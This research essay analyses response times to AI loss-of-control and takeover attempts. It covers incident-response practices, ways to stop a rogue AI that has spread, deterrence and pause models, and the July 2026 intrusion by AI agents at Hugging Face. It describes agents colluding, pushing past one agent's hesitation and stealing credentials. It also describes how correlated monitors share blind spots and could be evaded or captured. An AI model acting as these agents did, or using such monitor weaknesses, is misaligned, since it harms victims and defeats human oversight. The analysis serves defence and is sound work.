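On 16 October 2026, the US agencies responsible for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for AI developers. (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the title uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because an executive order requires the term in official communications.) The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting for "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits or undermine human oversight.

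The agencies want developers to build ways to quickly block or end an agent's activity before they need them. When something goes wrong, the developer should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and cancel any credentials the agents have obtained, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers' shutdown policies should cover failure of the monitoring system and tampering with it, as well as bad behaviour by an agent. Before restarting, developers should replay the incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk.

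Under these practices, staff would have to justify restarting a run rather than stopping it. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff needed a reason to stop a run that looked strange, and didn't find one. Automatic shutdown would have stopped it without anyone having to decide, at least if its behaviour had tripped the trigger. An agent that knows what trips the trigger can try to avoid it, so the agencies also advise developers to attack their own monitors and to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses.

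Developers are free to ignore the advice, and National Law Review's summary of the ten practices gives no time limit for any step. OpenAI's own 30-minute rule for unresolved alerts is stricter on timing. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar also points out that the practices tell a developer to cancel only the credentials it controls. If an agent has stolen access to a victim's systems, that access lasts until the victim cancels it, and the victim may not know about it until the developer gets in touch.

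The definition of a control incident excludes anything the operator told the agent to do, so it would not cover a chief executive who used the company's agents to seize power. The chief executive would also be one of the senior leaders whose approval the company needed to restart. Someone outside the leadership, such as a cloud provider, a government or employees willing to disobey, would have to stop the agents. The agencies recommend independent auditors, who might notice such a plan but couldn't switch anything off.

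CISA, the cybersecurity agency, has since issued guidance calling for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents (Eddy, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, 3 December 2026).

### Stopping an AI that has already spread

If a rogue AI runs in a few known data centres, a government can order their owners to cut the power. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND considered a much worse case, in which copies are already running on computers around the world. He examined three options and found serious problems with all of them. Nobody has tried any of them on this scale, so the preparation column below describes the arrangements needed rather than the time they would take.

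| Option | Intended effect | Preparation | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the internet | Copies can't coordinate or reach new computers | Agreement among network operators in nearly every country | Halts payments, deliveries and much of the responders' own communication |
| Explode nuclear weapons at high altitude | Electromagnetic pulses disable electronics over a wide area | The weapons exist, but nuclear states would have to warn and trust one another | Wrecks power grids and civilian electronics, and might start a nuclear war |
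| Release software or AI that hunts the rogue AI | Deletes the copies or crowds them out of their computers | Developers must build and test it before the emergency | Could disrupt the computers it enters or escape control itself |

A single government can shut down its part of the internet quickly. In January 2011, Egypt's government took most of the country's networks offline within about half an hour. The shutdown lasted five days and cost at least $90 million by the OECD's estimate. But Egypt only had to instruct a handful of large providers, whereas the global internet is tens of thousands of separately run networks. A shutdown also wouldn't stop the copies from running. Responders would have to find and delete them before reconnecting, or the AI could resume where it had left off. OpenAI needed ten days to find every version of one model on its own computers, so a worldwide search without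 the internet would probably take far longer.

A missile could deliver a nuclear weapon in about half an hour, but the weapon's electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics unevenly. In July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The pulse put out about 300 streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, but most of the islands' lights stayed on. Modern electronics may be more fragile, but military facilities shielded against such pulses would be among the most likely to survive, and their computers might be the most useful to a hostile AI.

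Software that hunts other software has a small precedent. In August 2003, someone released Welchia, a worm that entered Windows computers, tried to remove another worm called Blaster, and installed the security patch that kept Blaster out. Welchia itself produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks. An AI built to hunt another AI would need far more ability and independence than Welchia had, so losing control of it would be a bigger problem.

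These options would also take longer to decide on because of the damage they would cause. A government might unplug a data centre on a suspicion, but it would want to be nearly certain before blacking out a continent, and gathering the evidence would give the AI more time to spread. Once the time to decide is included, the options that are quickest to carry out could therefore have the longest response times.

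Elika Somani and colleagues at RAND Europe examine the period before such a crisis in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025). They divide the response into detection, escalation (passing the warning to people who can act) and containment, and want governments and developers to agree beforehand on warning signs, plans and reporting channels. This preparation takes comparatively few resources and does little harm if the emergency never comes. The plans are most useful while the AI still depends on a few data centres, so officials would have to act on them early, when the evidence is weakest.

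### Warning a rival government

A government that detects an attack from foreign computers needs to know whether it comes from the foreign government or from an AI system that neither government controls, and it might easily guess wrong. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military writers repeatedly treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. If an American company's AI attacked Chinese networks, China might blame the US government.

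The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents, which could help with this problem. There seems to be no public evidence that either government has used it to warn the other. The channel may be working in secret, but people outside the two governments have no reason to count on it yet.

Setting up a hotline is easier than getting rival governments to use and trust it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their crisis hotline in June 1963 and had it working by the end of August. But in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two countries had lines for the purpose. A hotline for AI emergencies would save time only if the other side answered and each government believed the other when it denied responsibility.

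### The Soviet bomb of 1949

The Soviet Union's first nuclear test, on 29 August 1949, shows how much longer governments can take to decide than to detect. On 3 September, an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected unusually radioactive dust. All 111 earlier alerts had turned out to have natural causes, so the US Air Force had laboratories check the dust. A panel of experts confirmed on 19 September that it came from a bomb, and President Truman told the public on 23 September.

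Detection therefore took five days, and confirmation another 16. This was impressive, since American intelligence had thought the Soviets would most likely get their first bomb in mid-1953. But Truman didn't order work on the hydrogen bomb until 31 January 1950, 155 days after the test. In between, his scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme, and other officials argued for one. He approved NSC 68, the broader plan for rearmament, only in September 1950, after the Korean War had begun. The United States first tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, more than three years after the Soviet test.

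The detection of the first Soviet bomb is a poor model of an AI takeover in several ways. An AI training run produces nothing like radioactive dust, which crosses borders. The bomb already worked when the Americans detected it, so Truman was deciding how to live with it rather than how to stop it. He also had time for a long debate, because the Soviets had only just tested their first bomb and the United States had well over a hundred.

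Governments can decide much faster when they see a deadline. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on October 14, 1962, President Kennedy saw the pictures on the 16th, and a naval blockade began on the 24th. Kennedy had pictures his advisers could hardly dispute, and the blockade used ships the navy already had. The ten days from photograph to blockade are probably close to the fastest a large government can act against a rival. A government that suspected an AI takeover would probably not have evidence as clear as Kennedy's.

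### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states should prepare their response in advance and tell their rivals about it. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state tries to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with hidden cyberattacks that spoil the training of new models. If those fail, the rivals can openly attack power and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. A government that expects this has little reason to try.

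The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each side's second-strike forces can retaliate even after a nuclear attack has succeeded. But sabotage has to work before the other side's AI makes it impossible, so the strategy depends on rivals recognising the bid in time.

Suppose a project would gain a decisive lead six months after automating its own research. If foreign spies need three months to be confident about what is happening and their government decides in ten days, about 80 days remain for sabotage. If the government takes 130 days to decide, as Truman did after announcing the Soviet atomic test, the project gains its lead before the government acts.

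Rivals also have to prepare the sabotage in advance. The Stuxnet computer worm, which reportedly took the United States and Israel years to develop, destroyed perhaps 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months. An attack like that delays a project without ending it, so the rivals might have to repeat it against a defender who now knows what to look for.

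Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, challenged the timing assumption in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Satellites can find data centres, but they can't see a better training method, which may be what gives a project its lead. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that inspectors concentrate on the stage of producing uranium and plutonium, which needs large plants and can leave detectable traces. The final assembly of a bomb can happen in a small laboratory and is hard to observe. Governments have also tended to improve their detection tools in bursts, after a crisis. Inspectors gained broader powers only after the 1991 discovery that they had missed most of Iraq's secret programme. If AI follows the same pattern, the first serious bid may come before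 rivals have the tools to recognise it.

Defenders of the strategy can answer that a state doesn't need perfect information to fear sabotage. AI companies employ thousands of people and have weak security, so spies might learn about a breakthrough from internal messages before satellites could see any sign of it. This answer is reasonable for projects that already have spies inside them, but weaker if a small group of leaders, or an AI system acting on its own, also hides the bid from the company's staff.

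Even with good spies, governments might disagree about what they saw. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Patell and Guest add that a rival may doubt whether AI can produce a decisive advantage at all, whether the United States is close to one, and whether it would use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival. A government with these doubts might wait too long to act, while a more frightened one might bomb an ordinary commercial project. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think such preventive conflict is most likely, and other researchers consider it very unlikely.

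Revealing that a bid has been detected can also shorten the time left to stop it. Allison and Herzog describe research which found that states building a nuclear bomb in secret may start racing to finish it if they fear exposure. An AI project that found foreign software in its cooling systems might likewise abandon caution and rush.

### How long an agreement leaves to respond

Rival states could instead agree to pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. One of them, the leader, is six months ahead. If the other secretly resumes development, the leader's response is to restart its own. Unless the pause is due to end sooner, it keeps its lead only if

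*time to detect the cheating + time to restart < follower's catch-up time.*

The follower needs 12 months from the start of the pause to close the leader's six-month lead. It initially makes about 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas, but it slows down as it gets closer because it has less to absorb and must rely more on its own research.

The leader's safety margin then shrinks even if both countries obey the agreement. Their AI stays the same, but both keep installing chips, and Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months. He also assumes diminishing returns, so the follower's research capacity doubles only once a year. A follower that cheats later in the pause starts with the same AI but more chips, so it catches up sooner.

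| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Would both countries accept the cost of enough monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | No |

Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would catch it in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later. If the cheating began after two years of compliance, a government that took five months to detect it and decide what to do, as the United States did between the Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb decision, would have about three weeks left to restart its programme.

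The last column comes from a second part of the model, in which each country compares cheating with cooperating. Gan assigns a value of 2.5 to cooperation, 3.2 to successful cheating and 1.0 to the open race that follows if the other country catches the cheating in time. With these values, a 32% chance of getting caught in time makes cheating no better than cooperating. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, and the monitoring needed then costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. Gan compares his model with the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause.

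An agreement that gives cheats a 32% chance of getting caught in time may deter a calculating government, but one that cheats anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that 68% to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, which is over three times the most that either country would accept.

If the leader needs one month to restart, the agreement lasts 14.8 months instead of 18.9, and if it needs two, the agreement lasts 10.9. Each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months, which is a strong reason to prepare the restart in advance. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to at least 31.8 months, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement from the start.

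The time is shorter when rivals are more equal. A follower six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader and no need to copy it, would catch up in 4.4 months. Countries with programmes this similar would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example.

These figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. Gan takes the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from judgments by the AI Futures Project, and he chose the values of cooperation, cheating and racing himself. He assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, that both governments see and believe each finding, and that a prompt restart restores the leader's position. He also treats being overtaken as decisive. Yet in his calibration, a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause would still reach the most advanced level of AI first, because the follower slows down once it has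 nobody to copy. The shrinking catch-up time is more reliable than any of the dates because it depends only on AI staying frozen while the stock of chips grows.

In Gan's model, the leader may also detect cheating in time but prefer not to respond. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a full-speed race has a very high chance of catastrophe, which Gan puts at 80% when both countries take part. At that level of risk, the leader would rather fall behind than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months, when safety research has made a race less deadly. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, the agreement works from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

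## Whether rival AI systems shorten the response

AI systems that watch for a takeover might operate as fast as the system attempting one, so they could respond quickly even to a very fast attempt. Omohundro had this in mind when he suggested that AIs could monitor other AIs. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face offers some evidence about this, because the defenders and investigators also relied on AI.

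### What AI did for the defenders in July

Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out real threats from its security alerts, and credits this system with exposing the intrusion by connecting several signals. The company still took about two days to respond. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, reports that the system had pieced together the attack but hadn't given it a high enough priority to page the staff on call. noze, summarising the same company timeline, says the signals were never connected while the attack was under way. If Hatagale is right, the AI had already found the attack, and the delay came in alerting staff.

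Once staff knew about the intrusion, AI saved them a lot of time. Hugging Face ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events and says they did in hours what usually takes days. In a later report quoted by skybrian, the company calls doing this by hand "impractical", because the few steps that worked were hidden among thousands that failed. Hatagale counted only 56 recorded actions that took data out. The attacking agents had also scrambled much of what they moved. After an AI model worked out the scrambling key, defenders found four times as many secrets as a simple search of the logs had found. Any stolen password the defenders missed might have let the agents back in.

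Hugging Face first tried to analyse the breach with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, because a message full of attack commands looks much the same whether an attacker or an investigator sends it. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own computers. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations access to OpenAI's models without the restrictive filters.

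Arranging such access in advance would avoid the delay, but the company that runs the model would still decide who gets it. If the company's leaders were attempting a power grab, or a rogue deployment controlled its systems, rivals could lose their best defensive tools when they most needed them. They could keep using any open-weight model they had already downloaded, though it may be less capable than the attacker's.

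Hugging Face also couldn't use AI to identify the attacker. Five days after the company's disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Identifying them took evidence from both companies' records, so analysing Hugging Face's records faster would not have been enough.

### An investigator from the same family as the attackers

When Wijk and colleagues investigated the attack for METR, they had AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read much of the material. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. The investigators warn that they can't rule out that Sol lied to them, partly because reading about agents that colluded might have made it more inclined to collude. They noticed no specific case of lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed one.

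The investigators did notice ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two datasets. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label. The Sol agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the write-up might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the attacker had got approval from other agents on the message board.

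Wijk and colleagues still say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. But their analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which people then had to check. The work also depended on OpenAI's cooperation, including free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI's own filters got in the way here too, until the company provided a version of Sol without them. Investigators of an uncooperative company would not have had this help.

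### Tests carried out with hindsight

There are few independent measurements of how much AI speeds up detection or repair, and most of the available figures come from companies with something to sell or defend. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a preliminary test of "auto-review", a feature in which one model checks another's riskier actions before they go ahead. OpenAI ran it on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Elastic, a security vendor, claims that its detection rules already cover the kinds of behaviour the agents used.

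A system that flags dangerous actions in a known attack may do worse against an attacker that can adapt to it. It may also flag a great many harmless actions. Hatagale proposes a better test: replay Hugging Face's record of the attack and note which of the roughly 17,600 actions first sets off an alarm. An alarm at action 4,000 leaves far more time than one at action 11,000. The test should also include ordinary work, to show defenders how often the system raises false alarms.

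### Five watchers or one

Even if each watcher is unreliable, several of them might be hard to evade. Suppose five rivals are looking for a takeover attempt that has 30 exposed days, and each has a 2% chance per day of noticing it. If their chances are independent, the attempt escapes all five for the whole period with probability

*0.98^(5 × 30) = 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 5%.*

If the five watchers share the same blind spots, so that they all notice on the same day or not at all, they are no better than one. The probability of escape is then 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

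Noticing a 30-day attempt on day 29 would be too late, however, because opponents in the earlier worked example needed another 14 days to attribute the attempt, decide and act. They would have to notice it within about 16 days. Five independent watchers would fail to do this about 20% of the time, and five identical ones about 72% of the time.

Real watchers probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the five watchers are independent, except that a fifth of possible attempts use a method none of them can detect. An attempt then goes undetected for 30 days about 24% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05). With 50 watchers, the figure is still 20%, because adding watchers of the same kind doesn't help detect the method they all miss.

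### Why AI watchers tend to make the same mistakes

Models from different companies are less independent than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Among human forecasters, it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training did not meaningfully change the correlation between models.

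A standard formula for averaging forecasts gives a sense of how much this matters. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation *r*, their average is as good as that of

*n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

independent forecasters. Five people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.8 independent forecasters, whereas five models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth only 1.2. Spotting an intruder is a different task from forecasting, and these were older models, so the figure doesn't carry over directly. But it suggests that five AI watchers may be closer to one watcher than to five.

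Better models may still share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if both are generally accurate, or if they share a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, beyond what their accuracy alone would explain. Harder questions account for little of this trend, and switching to a different architecture may not reverse it. Companies and governments that all buy the best available monitor could therefore have similar blind spots even if they buy from different suppliers.

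Watchers can also fail together because they rely on the same software. In July, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, which other organisations also run. Several clusters inside Hugging Face looked separate, but a configuration error let one stolen credential open them all. Hatagale reports that the agents gained full control of two clusters within one second of each other. A watcher in each cluster would have added little protection if the same credential could disable every watcher.

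Two organizations that use identical models to watch for a takeover can still catch different things if they see different records. A bank sees payments, a cloud provider sees who rents its chips, and a parts supplier sees orders. An attacker that hides well from one may still be conspicuous to another. Independent records are probably easier to get than independent models, since different organizations hold them.

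However, the most revealing records are inside the company where the attempt begins. A rival's AI can't read that company's transcripts or internal messages without spying, so its daily chance of noticing the attempt early on may be close to zero. If only one of the five watchers in the example has access, the probability of escape goes back up to 55%. An outside auditor could add a second useful watcher and cut that probability to about 30%, provided it used its own AI and didn't rely on the company's model.

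### Whether the watchers might join in

An AI system that notices a takeover attempt could also decide to help it. The July agents, which ran on two different models, show how easily AI systems can start to cooperate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents didn't consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. One paused after recognising that running code on Hugging Face's servers would be unauthorised. Another then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

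These agents came from one developer, which had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, and most were trying to beat the same test. Their behavior is therefore weak evidence about what a rival company's system would do, especially if the attacker's success would hurt that system's goals. Some agents also objected to one another's plans. But an attacker could still try to recruit or mislead any AI monitor that reads what it writes. Defenders can reduce this risk by having some monitors examine only network traffic or spending, where persuasion is harder.

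### Faster thinking doesn't shorten every step

Suppose a response takes ten days of analysis and ten days for people to decide. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the response falls from 20 days to 11, not to two. The same limit applies to attackers. An attempt that takes ten days of hacking and 300 days of construction falls from 310 days to 301. Each side saves nine days, because

*time saved = time spent on work AI can speed up × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up).*

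AI therefore gives an advantage to whichever side has more of that work to do. In the table, both sides get the same tenfold speed-up, and opponents could notice each attempt from its first day.

| Attempt | Who decides on the response | Exposed time | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 days of hacking | People | 25 → 2.5 days | 20 → 11 days | From 5 days early to 8.5 days late |
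| 25 days of hacking | AI, once it is available | 25 → 2.5 days | 20 → 2 days | From 5 days early to half a day early |
| 10 days of hacking, 300 of construction | People | 310 → 301 days | 20 → 11 days | 290 days early in both cases |

If a takeover attempt consists entirely of hacking, AI causes a defence that would have succeeded comfortably to fail, unless people also let AI decide how to respond. If the attempt requires construction, opponents who notice it early have plenty of time to respond even when people make the decisions, though they could still waste that time, as the committee does in *AI 2027*.

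Defenders gain most from AI when detection is the slowest step. In the first worked example, making detection and attribution ten times faster cuts the response from 24 days to about 13. That is fast enough to stop the 15-day attempt that previously succeeded, as long as the attacker doesn't speed up too. Detection took months in most of the AI incidents that came to light in 2026, so it could become much faster.

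But some defensive work is harder to speed up than attacking. Generous and colleagues expect AI to change research most where people can easily check whether an answer is right, because an AI system can then try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works. Much hacking is easy to check in this way. An attacker who tries a stolen password learns at once whether it works, while a defender has no quick way to confirm that every intruder is gone. According to a summary from SANS, a security training organisation, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because leftover test code looked just like real hacking tools. The summary's writer helped write the post-mortem it describes.

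Defenders can do some of their checkable work before a takeover attempt begins. OpenAI plans to have its own AI agents continually attack its research systems so it can repair flaws before anyone else finds them. This work doesn't add to the response time, but attackers can use the same months to search for flaws the defenders have missed.

### Letting AI act without waiting for people

In the table, only automatic decisions stop the fast attempt. OpenAI writes that safeguards need to "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", and it is building a limited version of this. Its monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff don't answer a serious alert promptly, OpenAI wants its systems to end the test automatically. This would have helped on the weekends in July when agents were acting faster than people.

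Ending a test wastes some of its owner's time and money. Disconnecting a hospital's network or attacking a foreign data centre does far more harm, so false alarms matter more as automatic responses become more drastic. Suppose each of the five watchers has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on any day. If any one of them can trigger the response, false alarms will trigger it about 18 times a year. Requiring two watchers to raise an alarm on the same day reduces this to about once every three years, but it increases the chance that a real attempt avoids triggering the response for 30 days from 5% to 89%.

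Combining alarms from different days would catch more attempts but bring back many of the false alarms. The calculations also assume that the watchers are independent. If they share a model, they may all mistake the same harmless activity for an attack, and people will trust their agreement more than they should.

According to SANS, the agents' early probes in the Hugging Face case were each too minor to trigger an escalation. Lowering the threshold would have caught them sooner but produced more false alarms. SANS instead recommends planting fake passwords and fake servers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use them, so an alarm from one is much stronger evidence of an intruder and a better basis for an automatic response. OpenAI is adding similar traps, but they will be less useful against a rogue deployment that can read the company's security plans and find out which passwords are fake.

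An attacker could also set off alarms deliberately. If a faked attack makes every rival shut down its AI for a day, the attacker has a day when no AI is watching. Repeated false alarms might persuade people to switch off the automatic response.

Automatic systems can make a situation worse by reacting to one another. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, partly because trading programs were responding to one another's sales. An automatic five-second pause on one exchange helped to end the fall, and prices largely recovered. In a confrontation between states, one side's defences could classify the other's automatic countermeasure as an attack and strike back before any official knew what had started the conflict. A pause is safer than a counterattack because it gives the other side's systems less to react to.

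Human delay can be valuable for the same reason. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. A system that retaliated automatically might have started a nuclear war. If the warning had been real, though, his doubt would have used up some of the few minutes his government had to respond.

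The most serious danger of delegation is that the attacker might take over the defender. To stop an intruder quickly, a defensive AI needs authority to cancel passwords, disconnect machines and shut down other AI systems. An attacker who controlled it could do all of this to its opponents. On 19 July, the agents at OpenAI obtained access tokens for cloud services that manage the company's stored secrets and access rights. A defensive AI would need to control systems of this kind. The defender might also be disloyal from the start, like Agent-4, which handles its company's cybersecurity in *AI 2027*.

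OpenAI's answer is to use several independent controls, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. If an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating each of three controls, it has a 0.1% chance of defeating all three. But if one administrator account can switch off all three and the attacker has a 10% chance of stealing it, the protection is hardly better than a single control. The automatic defender therefore shouldn't hold the credentials for the systems that monitor it, and people need a way to switch it off that doesn't depend on its own software.

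Companies and governments can limit the risk further by letting AI pause activity on their own machines while leaving permanent or outward-facing actions to people. This would help most against an attack that moves through a company's network within hours, since people would respond too late. A defender that can act only on its own machines can't stop copies of the attacking AI that are already running on someone else's computers. Fully automatic decisions would help much less against an attempt that needs 300 days of construction, because defenders would have enough time whether they took 11 days to respond or two.
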